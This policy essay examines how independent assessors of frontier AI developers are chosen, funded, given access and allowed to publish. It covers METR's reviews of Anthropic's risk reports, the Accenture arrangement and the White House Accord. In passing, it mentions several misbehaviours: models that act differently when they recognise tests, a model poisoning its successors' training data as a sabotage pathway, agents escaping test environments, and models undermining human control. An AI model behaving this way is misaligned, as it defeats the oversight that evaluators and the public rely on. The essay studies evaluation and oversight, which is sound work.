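Letting the client choose has advantages. Learning how a large company works is expensive, and an auditor who expects to return next year can spread the cost. In *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2004), Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's work for a company, and found no sign that it became more likely in long relationships. Their study followed audit firms, while the factory study, which seems to conflict with it, followed individual inspectors. A client could therefore keep the same firm for its knowledge but change the individual auditors, much as Sarbanes-Oxley requires for the partner in charge.

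Auditors also have a reputation to protect. When a scandal at the German technology company ComROAD embarrassed its auditor, KPMG, in 2002, shares in KPMG's other German clients fell by about 3%, and more of those clients than usual changed auditors. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. Yet Arthur Andersen, which had one of the best reputations in accounting, still approved Enron's accounts. Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that reputation does not keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight, even where a few large firms dominate the market.

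Reputation does most to keep auditors honest when outsiders eventually learn whether the auditor was right, and when the auditor would lose more from being wrong than from losing the client. Having the client pay is also less of a problem when the client would suffer most of the damage from a mistake. A company buying a factory wants its surveyor to find the cracks, and acquirers seem to have learned something from their fairness opinions for a similar reason. A frontier developer has some of this motive to find faults that would annoy paying customers, but much less to find faults that would harm third parties.

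### What does not carry over to AI

The repeat checks in Gujarat worked because everyone agreed how to measure dust in a chimney, so engineers could go to the same place, use the same method and compare the two readings. Company accounts leave more to judgement, but auditors share detailed rules, and bankruptcies eventually expose many errors.

Evaluators of AI have few such measures. Suppose two teams test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. They might choose different novices, allow different amounts of time or put different effort into drawing out the model's abilities, and so honestly reach opposite answers. A bonus for matching the second team's answer would reward the first team for guessing what the second will conclude. A regulator also cannot easily wait to see who was right, because the disasters that matter most are rare and may happen only once.

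A second team can still check an assessment by rerunning the same test on the same version of the model, or by reading the records of the first team's attempts to see whether its report describes them fairly. These checks would catch invented or selectively reported results, which were the main problem in Gujarat, but not a test that both teams ran correctly and that measures the wrong thing. Gujarat's plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their equipment properly that day, much as some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test.

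The size of the market also matters. In the first year of the experiment, Gujarat had 42 audit firms for hundreds of plants. There are only a few frontier developers and few evaluators able to examine their models, and some of those evaluators already work for several developers. Random assignment from such a short list would sometimes give a developer its usual evaluator.

The lack of agreed measures makes bias both more likely and harder to catch. Bazerman and colleagues argued that very little ambiguity is enough to bias a judgement, and whether an AI model is safe to release is far more ambiguous than a reading of chimney dust. The evidence for taking the choice of assessor away from the developer is therefore at least as strong as in Gujarat, but the evidence that this alone would produce accurate reports is weaker. The others who could choose and pay AI evaluators also have conflicts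 of interest.

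## Who chooses and pays the assessors of AI developers

Frontier developers run most of the evaluations in their own system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, identified who ran each evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and who funded the evaluator. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. Outside evaluators ran the other 166 or so, about two per system card.

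The same outside evaluators recur across developers' cards, and some take money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Their funding comes mainly from a group of foundations, companies and governments that is smaller than chance alone would explain. Evaluators that look independent of one another may therefore share a donor, and several could lose funding at once if that donor lost interest or disliked a finding.

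The paper covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, and an assessment that a developer never mentions will not appear in a system card. The paper also counts a quick benchmark run the same as weeks of expert work, so the 68% does not measure how much each side's tests mattered to a release.

Few outside organizations evaluate AI developers. Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the private groups, and two government bodies, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). METR relies on donations from supporters that include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and UK AISI, so UK AISI is an evaluator that also funds another evaluator. AI companies also give METR access to their models and tokens, the units they use to meter model use.

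### Consultancies

Large consultancies could add staff much faster than the nonprofits. On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work and will red-team models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intended). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, but this forecast does not commit Anthropic to paying Accenture a particular fee.

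Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them. It will pay for Accenture's work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company would prefer funding from a pooled fund or a government, but is paying because neither source exists yet.

Accenture also has a lot of other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its model Claude. Dario Amodei told BNN Bloomberg (2025) that tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Anthropic's coding tool, its "largest ever deployment". Bloomberg Government's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026) reports that Accenture expected its work with partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI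 and Palantir to more than double in a year.

The evaluation contract gives Accenture little reason to please Anthropic. Even if Anthropic's whole $200 million a year went to Accenture, it would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, which is $18 billion a quarter. The wider partnership is a bigger worry, because a report that Claude was dangerous would damage a product that Accenture's consultants are selling to their own clients. But Anthropic would be reluctant to dismiss such a large customer over one harsh report, which gives Accenture bargaining power that a small nonprofit lacks. As a heavy user of Claude, Accenture also wants to find faults that disrupt its own business, but it has less reason to look for dangers to people who are not its customers.

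On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter that would rule out this arrangement. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer, no payment that depends on what they find, and funding that would continue after an unflattering conclusion. Several signatories run evaluation groups, and a ban on other business would keep out the consultancies that compete with them. That is a reason to check their argument carefully, but the experiments on accountants also support it.

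Few large consultancies could meet the letter's condition. Deloitte helped develop tests of whether a model could carry out long virology tasks, and Anthropic reported those tests in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Five months later, Deloitte said it would make Claude available to about 470,000 staff. PwC has resold OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise since 2024.

Deloitte does not appear to have published its own report on the virology tests, so readers have only Anthropic's summary. Anthropic disclosed Faculty's earlier work for it, on tests of biological design, in the same card. The big firms' full public reports on AI developers tend to cover other subjects. For instance, EY has audited how Facebook, Instagram and several Google services comply with the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the platforms to publish the results.

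### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls will monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
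- An internal team will check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board will oversee all of this, receive reports from the internal and external auditors, and make sure the company fixes what they find.

The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

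The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they agreed to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, so the auditors will start work before the companies have to set those standards. The board committees will only "aim" to meet by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

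Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai also warns against letting a firm audit controls it helped design, which could easily happen if companies ask their new auditors for advice on the January standards.

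Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that only accredited firms may do the work. Schellman already has a customer among the Accord's signatories. It certified Anthropic's management of AI risks against an international standard in January 2025. Accreditation would favour firms with established audit procedures over small research groups that may understand the models better. Desai accepts that the work needs both kinds of expertise, and the gap in the Accord exists regardless of Schellman's commercial interest.

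European lawmakers have already written rules of this kind for another industry. Under the Digital Services Act, the auditor of a very large platform must not have sold it other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. The auditor also must not serve for more than ten years in a row or charge a fee that depends on the result. The platform still chooses and pays the auditor. Copying these rules into the Accord would help, but they might not exclude Accenture, whose main tie to Anthropic is that it uses Claude and helps others adopt it. The AI Evaluator Forum's broader wording would cover that tie.

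The companies could strengthen the Accord without waiting for a government. If the independent board committee hired the auditor, set the fee and had sole power to dismiss the auditor, the executives who want to launch a model would have less control over the person judging it. American companies have chosen their financial auditors in much this way since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The committee would still owe its duties to shareholders, who don't bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

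### Audit laws and bills

Some legislators want to make outside audits compulsory. The best-developed proposals rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses to check developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it a regulatory market, and to the policy writer Dean Ball, who compares it to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

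| Measure | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance |
| Connecticut's AI law | Enacted in spring 2026 | In a pilot lasting several years, the state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates help a company in court |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developers must explain how they use third parties, but need not hire an auditor |
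| California SB 813 | Failed in the 2026 session | A certificate from an accredited verifier would have protected a developer from lawsuits |
| Virginia's study | Under way | A state commission is examining the verifier model |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | The largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers, which would report to federal overseers |

SB 315 is the firmest of the American measures. According to GovAI, it requires developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with the section of the act that makes them publish a safety framework. Such an audit can establish whether a developer followed the rules, but not necessarily whether its framework is strict enough to prevent a disaster. California's approach could change, because officials are still working out how to implement SB 53. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust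 but Verify* that their choices will matter well beyond the state.

The FRONTIER Act goes further by sending verifiers' reports to federal officials. OpenAI supports the act, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). But AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, under both the act and the state verifier schemes.

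### Other ways to choose and pay

An assessor depends on whoever pays it, and may also depend on whoever chose it and whoever can end the job early.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires a firm | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Nonprofit that refuses fees | Developer, by invitation | Donors | Developer or donors |
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers | Developers jointly, or taxpayers | The fund's managers |
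| Licensed verifiers | Developer, from an approved list | Developer | Developer, by switching; the state, by withdrawing the licence |
| Industry standards body | The body's managers | Member companies | The body's managers, under pressure from members |
| Public agency | Officials | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Elected politicians |
| Required insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Insurer; the developer, by changing insurers |

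METR and Transluce are nonprofits that refuse payment, so they have no fee to lose, but they still depend on developers for access. Their defenders can reply that a respected group would announce that it had lost access, which would embarrass the developer. This threat works best against companies that already care about their reputation for safety. It also doesn't increase the nonprofits' capacity. METR sent one person to Anthropic for its first embedded assessment, and the Accord alone has six signatories.

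If developers paid into a common fund and its managers assigned the evaluators, no single company could reward an evaluator for leniency. Money need not be an obstacle, since the fund would have $1.2 billion a year if all six signatories of the Accord each paid the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest. But a company could leave a voluntary fund after a harsh report, or contributors could together press for lenient managers.

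A compulsory levy would deal with the first problem. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act funds inspections of financial auditors this way, through a fee that listed companies cannot withhold when they dislike an inspection. The managers would also need to come from outside the industry, and developers would need a legal duty to give the managers' evaluators access. The Gujarat experiment did not test central payment in isolation.

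Supporters of licensed private verifiers argue that legislators and agencies understand AI less well than the laboratories do, and that competition would make verifiers keep their standards current. But verifiers would be competing for business from the companies they judge. Credit rating agencies compete under a federal registration scheme, and American garages need a state licence to test emissions, yet both have been too lenient with their customers. Krywko reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so private verifiers may also struggle to keep up.

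The reply is that a government can withdraw a licence, which would cost a verifier all its clients at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest but damaging report raises the chance of losing a $10 million client by 30 percentage points. Honesty then costs the verifier $3 million on average. If it has four such clients, its licence is worth $40 million, and it does better to be honest as long as

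chance of being caught in a false report > 3 ÷ 40 = 7.5%

A verifier with only one client has a licence worth $10 million, so the chance would have to exceed 30%. Because there are few frontier AI developers, many verifiers would have only one client. Regulators would also find it hard to prove that a report was false, since competent evaluators can honestly disagree. Licensing would work better if verifiers also served other industries, or if a developer needed the regulator's permission to change verifiers after a bad report.

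In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, reports that by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release.

Companies that set their own tests are likely to choose ones they can pass, and might also choose ones that are cheap for them but expensive for a new rival. FINRA's defenders can point out that brokers dealing with the public must join, that the SEC approves its rules, and that it can expel members. An AI body would need similar public supervision, which nobody now has the legal power to provide. Without that supervision, the body would resemble the Accord with shared tests added. Shared tests would still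 be an improvement, because a single developer could no longer pick the evaluator with the easiest method.

A public agency could assess AI developers. GovAI notes that public inspectors already work on site in American banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses. An AI agency with the same right of entry would not need an invitation, and developers could not dismiss it, though politicians could. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI and added the task of resisting foreign rules that burden American technology companies. A government that sees its developers as champions in a race with China may not want its own staff to find that the leading model is unsafe.

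Legislators can make an agency harder to redirect by giving its leaders fixed terms, requiring it to publish its findings and funding it with fees from developers, as nuclear power developers largely fund the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Staffing is also difficult because AI companies pay far more than governments. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* suggests a way to divide the work by distinguishing evaluations developed by a government alone, by a government with contractors, by outside groups with grants, and by AI companies. An agency could develop tests involving secret weapons information itself and pay specialists to build others. It would have to be careful about using a developer's tests, because the developer could then influence the result without choosing the assessor.

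**Required insurance.** AI Frontiers wants the law to make developers buy liability insurance, so that insurers put their own capital behind each assessment.

In the worked example, if the law made the developer insure the 200 of loss it is liable for, the premium, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, would be 6 at a 3% chance of danger and about 40 after an alarm. The developer would rather spend 20 on the safeguard. If no safeguard existed, it would still release a flagged model, because it would expect to earn about 80 and pay 40. If it had to insure the full 2,000, the premium after an alarm would be about 400, and it would hold the model back. The effect of compulsory insurance therefore depends on how much of the harm the policy has to cover.

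It also depends on whether insurers can price the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose one would cost $100 billion. At a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the fair premium is $100 million, and at 1 in 100 it is $1 billion. Ten years without a catastrophe would hardly help an insurer choose between these figures, because such a decade is 99% likely in the first case and 90% likely in the second.

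Insurers cover some rare disasters, such as earthquakes, but they have geological records and models for those. Terrorism is probably a closer comparison to AI, because attackers adapt. After September 11, 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to pay part of the largest losses. Similar government backing for AI would keep insurance available but weaken insurers' reason to look for the worst dangers. Without that backing, a thinly funded insurer could collect premiums for years and then go bankrupt in a catastrophe, leaving victims unpaid.

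A rough price can still be useful, because an insurer can charge more for a developer whose agents have escaped their test environments without knowing the exact chance of a catastrophe. It can also refuse cover until the developer lets in an assessor of the insurer's choice. But a commentary in Fortune (2026) in favour of the FRONTIER Act argues that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risk, and that independent verification has to come first. On that view, insurance depends on a market for assessors and cannot replace it.

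Insurers could start with smaller and more frequent losses, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files. Within a few years, they would learn from claims which assessors predicted those losses well. That record might still be weak evidence of how well the assessors predict catastrophes.

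## Setting the scope, the access and the right to publish

An insurer or a public fund could choose an excellent assessor and still learn very little if the developer controls what the assessor examines, what it may see and what it may publish. The developer could limit the assessment to a question that hardly matters, while leaving the assessor free to reach any conclusion about it.

### What the assessor examines

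New York City's rules on hiring software show how a duty to audit can shrink to almost nothing. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars an employer from using an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The audit is mostly one calculation. The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and then divides:

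impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

If the tool selects 40% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can post the 0.6 and keep using the tool. The auditor does not have to look at age or disability, or check whether the tool picks people who do the job well.

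Few employers post the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. They may have overlooked some pages, but a job applicant would probably have overlooked them too.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence such as a recruiter's opinion. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and need not publish its reasoning. An employer whose recruiters also read every application may conclude that the law does not apply. The researchers call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell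 a violation from a lawful exemption.

An employer with a bad result has a strong reason to decide it is exempt, since a posted ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected candidate sue. Officials have also struggled to tell who is breaking the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

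AI developers can narrow an assessment just as much without hiding anything. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considered only the danger that Anthropic's models might take harmful actions on their own initiative and so contribute to a later catastrophe. It listed nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) points out that Anthropic's argument left out other dangers, including help for novices who want to make biological weapons. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was low, but quoting that as a finding that Claude was safe would go well beyond what the assessment covered.

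The date an assessment covers matters as much as the dangers it covers. In November 2026, METR published its opinion of the risk from models that Anthropic had on July 15, sixteen weeks earlier. That opinion is useful for judging Anthropic's reasoning in July, but much less useful for deciding what to do with a model from November.

A developer can also choose a claim that is easy to defend. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR objected that AI might greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, which could also be dangerous. METR could raise this point because it was free to criticise the question. A reviewer with a stricter brief would have been limited to judging the evidence on full automation.

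### What the assessor sees

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels, a scale of how much confidence an audit can justify, which depends on how much access the auditor has and how much it has to take on trust. The lowest level, AAL-1, is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. At higher levels, the auditor sees more of the organisation and relies less on what the company tells it. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous checking that should still work if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

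They place the best current practice at about AAL-1. They want frontier developers in general to start there, and the most advanced ones to aim for AAL-2 in the near term. The top levels would need methods that don't exist yet. A level describes the audit, not the company, so a developer could pass an audit at AAL-1 and get alarming results from a more thorough one at AAL-3.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies under assessment, describes a smaller role for outsiders. It says that third parties supplement a developer's own assessment by confirming its results, challenging its methods or supplying expertise that the developer lacks, and that the developer decides when it needs them.

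These two accounts lead to different demands for access. A biologist who reruns a test of a model's knowledge about pathogens needs the test, the model and perhaps a version of it with fewer safeguards. An auditor checking whether the company is telling the truth needs to read records and interview staff that the company did not select. If a developer offers only the first kind of access but advertises the result as independent oversight, readers will think the assessor knew more than it did.

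The narrower role has advantages. A specialist with one question can often answer it before a launch, and the developer can hand over less material that might leak. Evaluators are attractive targets for thieves. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached in either, but a developer might reasonably hesitate to send its training secrets to a small nonprofit.

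An embedded arrangement can reduce that risk, because the evaluator goes to the data. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six people from METR about the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team, according to the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic also gave them company computers and workspace, which should make it easier to keep sensitive files inside the building. Anthropic said it aimed to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

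### What the assessor may publish

A developer can block publication of a review if it has a veto, or remove particular material if it has a redaction right. Redaction does less damage if the assessor is allowed to tell readers that something is missing and whether the conclusions depended on it.

Vetoes also affect what people can infer when a review isn't published. The test in the worked example flags 121 of 1,000 models, 24 of which are dangerous. Suppose developers veto every review in which the test flags the model. If each developer has to announce a review before it starts, the public can infer that a model whose review never appears has about a 20% chance of being dangerous.

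Now suppose that half of all models get no review and nobody announces reviews in advance. Outsiders then can't tell a vetoed review from one that never happened, and a model without a published review has only about a 5% chance of being dangerous. A veto therefore helps a developer much less if it has announced the review in advance.

Developers keep evidence private because it could help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic, for example, considers information about computing power and training commercially sensitive.

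The first reason is hard to dispute. The second is more awkward, because details of how a company is making faster progress can be both valuable to its competitors and the best evidence of how dangerous that progress is. People who worry about a race between developers have some reason to want these details kept secret, since publishing them could speed up other companies, but they also have reason to want them published, since governments will not act on a danger they don't know about.

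Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued for more openness on different grounds. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubted that the field was ready for "auditing". Nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. In Cotra's view, the field cannot develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

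Since competent evaluators can honestly disagree, readers who see only one verdict have no way to tell how close the call was.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic is the best case for studying these terms because it has repeatedly brought back the same evaluator, METR. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk arguments five times and made its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

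| METR's work | What METR saw | Who could veto or redact | Verdict | What Anthropic changed or did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: review of the pilot sabotage report | The full report, an internal review, test data, written answers and staff interviews | Anthropic redacted its own report, and METR judged the redactions publicly; METR could not publish some of the answers | Agreed that the risk was very low; doubted parts of the argument | Revised the report during the review and disclosed more about its models |
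| March 2026: review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | The full report, including five passages missing from the public version, and other private material | Anthropic redacted its own report | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible; found several weak subclaims | Produced a revised report, which METR also reviewed |
| May 2026: review of the argument about automated research | An internal review, some internal monitoring results and details of a staff survey | Anthropic redacted passages of a related report that METR had seen in full | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support this | Planned a revised report, which METR covered in a second review |
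| October 2026: review of the argument about misalignment | Only the internal version of the August risk report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it; it redacted nothing | Agreed that the risk was low, but found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment | None reported with the review |
| November 2026: assessment of research speed | Internal data, the private risk report and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had | Progress was probably about twice as fast as before | Broadly agreed; refused to show the redacted evidence to British MPs |
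| November 2026: review of the argument about automated research | The private risk report and the data from the assessment | The same terms as for the assessment | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought an early warning threshold might already have been crossed | None mentioned in its December letter to MPs |

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about catastrophic risk in all five reviews, but its criticisms became more serious over the year. Several of them concerned whether Anthropic had good enough grounds for that conclusion. Reading only METR's overall conclusions could therefore make the reviews seem less critical than they were.

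In the October 2025 review, METR saw much more than the public did. Anthropic gave it an unredacted draft, a critical review by an internal team, samples of data from its alignment tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its conclusions would depend on and asked follow-up questions, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it.

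METR could not publish the answers to the checklist, and it had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith. A developer trying to game the review could probably have succeeded. Brundage and colleagues likewise describe current practice as one in which the auditor still takes a good deal on trust.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the company's redactions, an unusual request for an evaluator. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether Anthropic had reasonably weighed them against the public interest, and whether any of the removed material affected METR's disagreements with the company. It found the redactions small and justified.

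METR wanted readers to know more about how Opus 4 differed from earlier and later models, because its view of the risk relied on that. In response, Anthropic said in the public version that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power, along with some details of the differences. METR thought it was right to keep the estimate itself private.

The argument changed during the review as well. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final one listed 9 minor and 3 significant. Some of the final issues were new, so the difference is not the number of faults that Anthropic fixed. METR classed none as critical, its term for an issue serious enough to make it reject the main conclusion. Anthropic clearly responded to criticism of its document, but the models it covered were already in public use by then.

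In March 2026, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of sabotage, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. It worried that Opus 4.6 might recognise some of the alignment tests and behave better in them. It also knew of some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, which suggested that the assessment might have missed more.

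Anthropic could not have used those quiet weeks as evidence when it decided to release the model. A verdict that depends on them can reassure people about the decision without showing that it was sound at the time.

The same thing happened more starkly in May. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material Anthropic supplied, including the survey questions it had asked its staff about how they used the model. METR concluded that the results offered little evidence about the risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and their framing could affect the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

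METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a key field suggested that the model was not capable enough. METR recommended a larger survey with better questions, and other indicators that would give earlier warning.

This example shows why the assessor needs evidence of its own. If Anthropic had limited METR to the material in the report, METR would have had to either reject a conclusion it believed or approve one the report had not established. METR could also publish that it agreed with the conclusion but that the report had not established it. An evaluator that could only answer "agree" or "disagree" would have given Anthropic an unqualified endorsement.

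### The October review and the new terms

METR's October 20, 2026 review had the weakest formal terms that METR has detailed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it.

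They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from misalignment was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version also lowered their opinion of the company's monitoring.

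Anthropic allowed all of this to be published without redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues made some minor changes in response to the company's comments, but changed none of their conclusions during its review. This counts in Anthropic's favour, but it is a weaker guide to how other developers would act, or how Anthropic would act when a harsh review might threaten a much larger decision.

The veto may also have influenced the reviewers without Anthropic using it. An evaluator who knows that the client can block publication might soften a sentence so that the rest gets published. The published wording suggests that there was little of this, but outsiders cannot compare the review with what the reviewers would have written under freer terms.

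METR agreed to the October review before Anthropic announced its new arrangements on October 15, and expected different terms for later work. 春夏冬 reports that under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analysis. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed redaction and transparency among the areas where its policy had changed.

Anthropic now wants evaluators to have no equity in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. METR meets the financial part of that test more easily than Accenture does, because Accenture has other business with Anthropic.

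### High access and heavy redaction

In the November assessment, access improved faster than the right to publish. METR placed the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and the use of AI. As usual, METR took no payment.

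Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions. It worked from records and interviews and did not ask to test the unreleased models.

The access let METR compare Anthropic's public risk report with the private version. In the August public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, as Brinsa recounts, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times on one of the company's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly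 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was not false, and the private one was hedged in both directions. But the public version would have led readers to think that Anthropic was comfortably below two, and the private one that it was at about two. Outsiders could not have discovered this difference, however carefully they read the public statement.

By METR's own estimate, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR also guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

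METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching them. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some of the removed material was hard even to describe without revealing it.

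The remaining public evidence can be interpreted in very different ways. Using benchmark scores, METR calculated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny reports that other methods gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure might mean that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, or that its earlier figures were too low. METR settled on about two partly because of evidence it could not show.

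METR noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions a more serious problem, because outside experts might have read the same data differently. Brinsa reports that METR thought the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

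Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a similar defence and admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Because the assessment concerned the techniques that make a developer faster, this is where the commercial reason for secrecy is most persuasive and also where secrecy most harms the public.

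METR applied what it had learned to Anthropic's August risk report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Cotra went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

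This shows that Anthropic and its evaluator disagree about a threshold, which is more than most developers' assessments reveal, but readers cannot check who is right.

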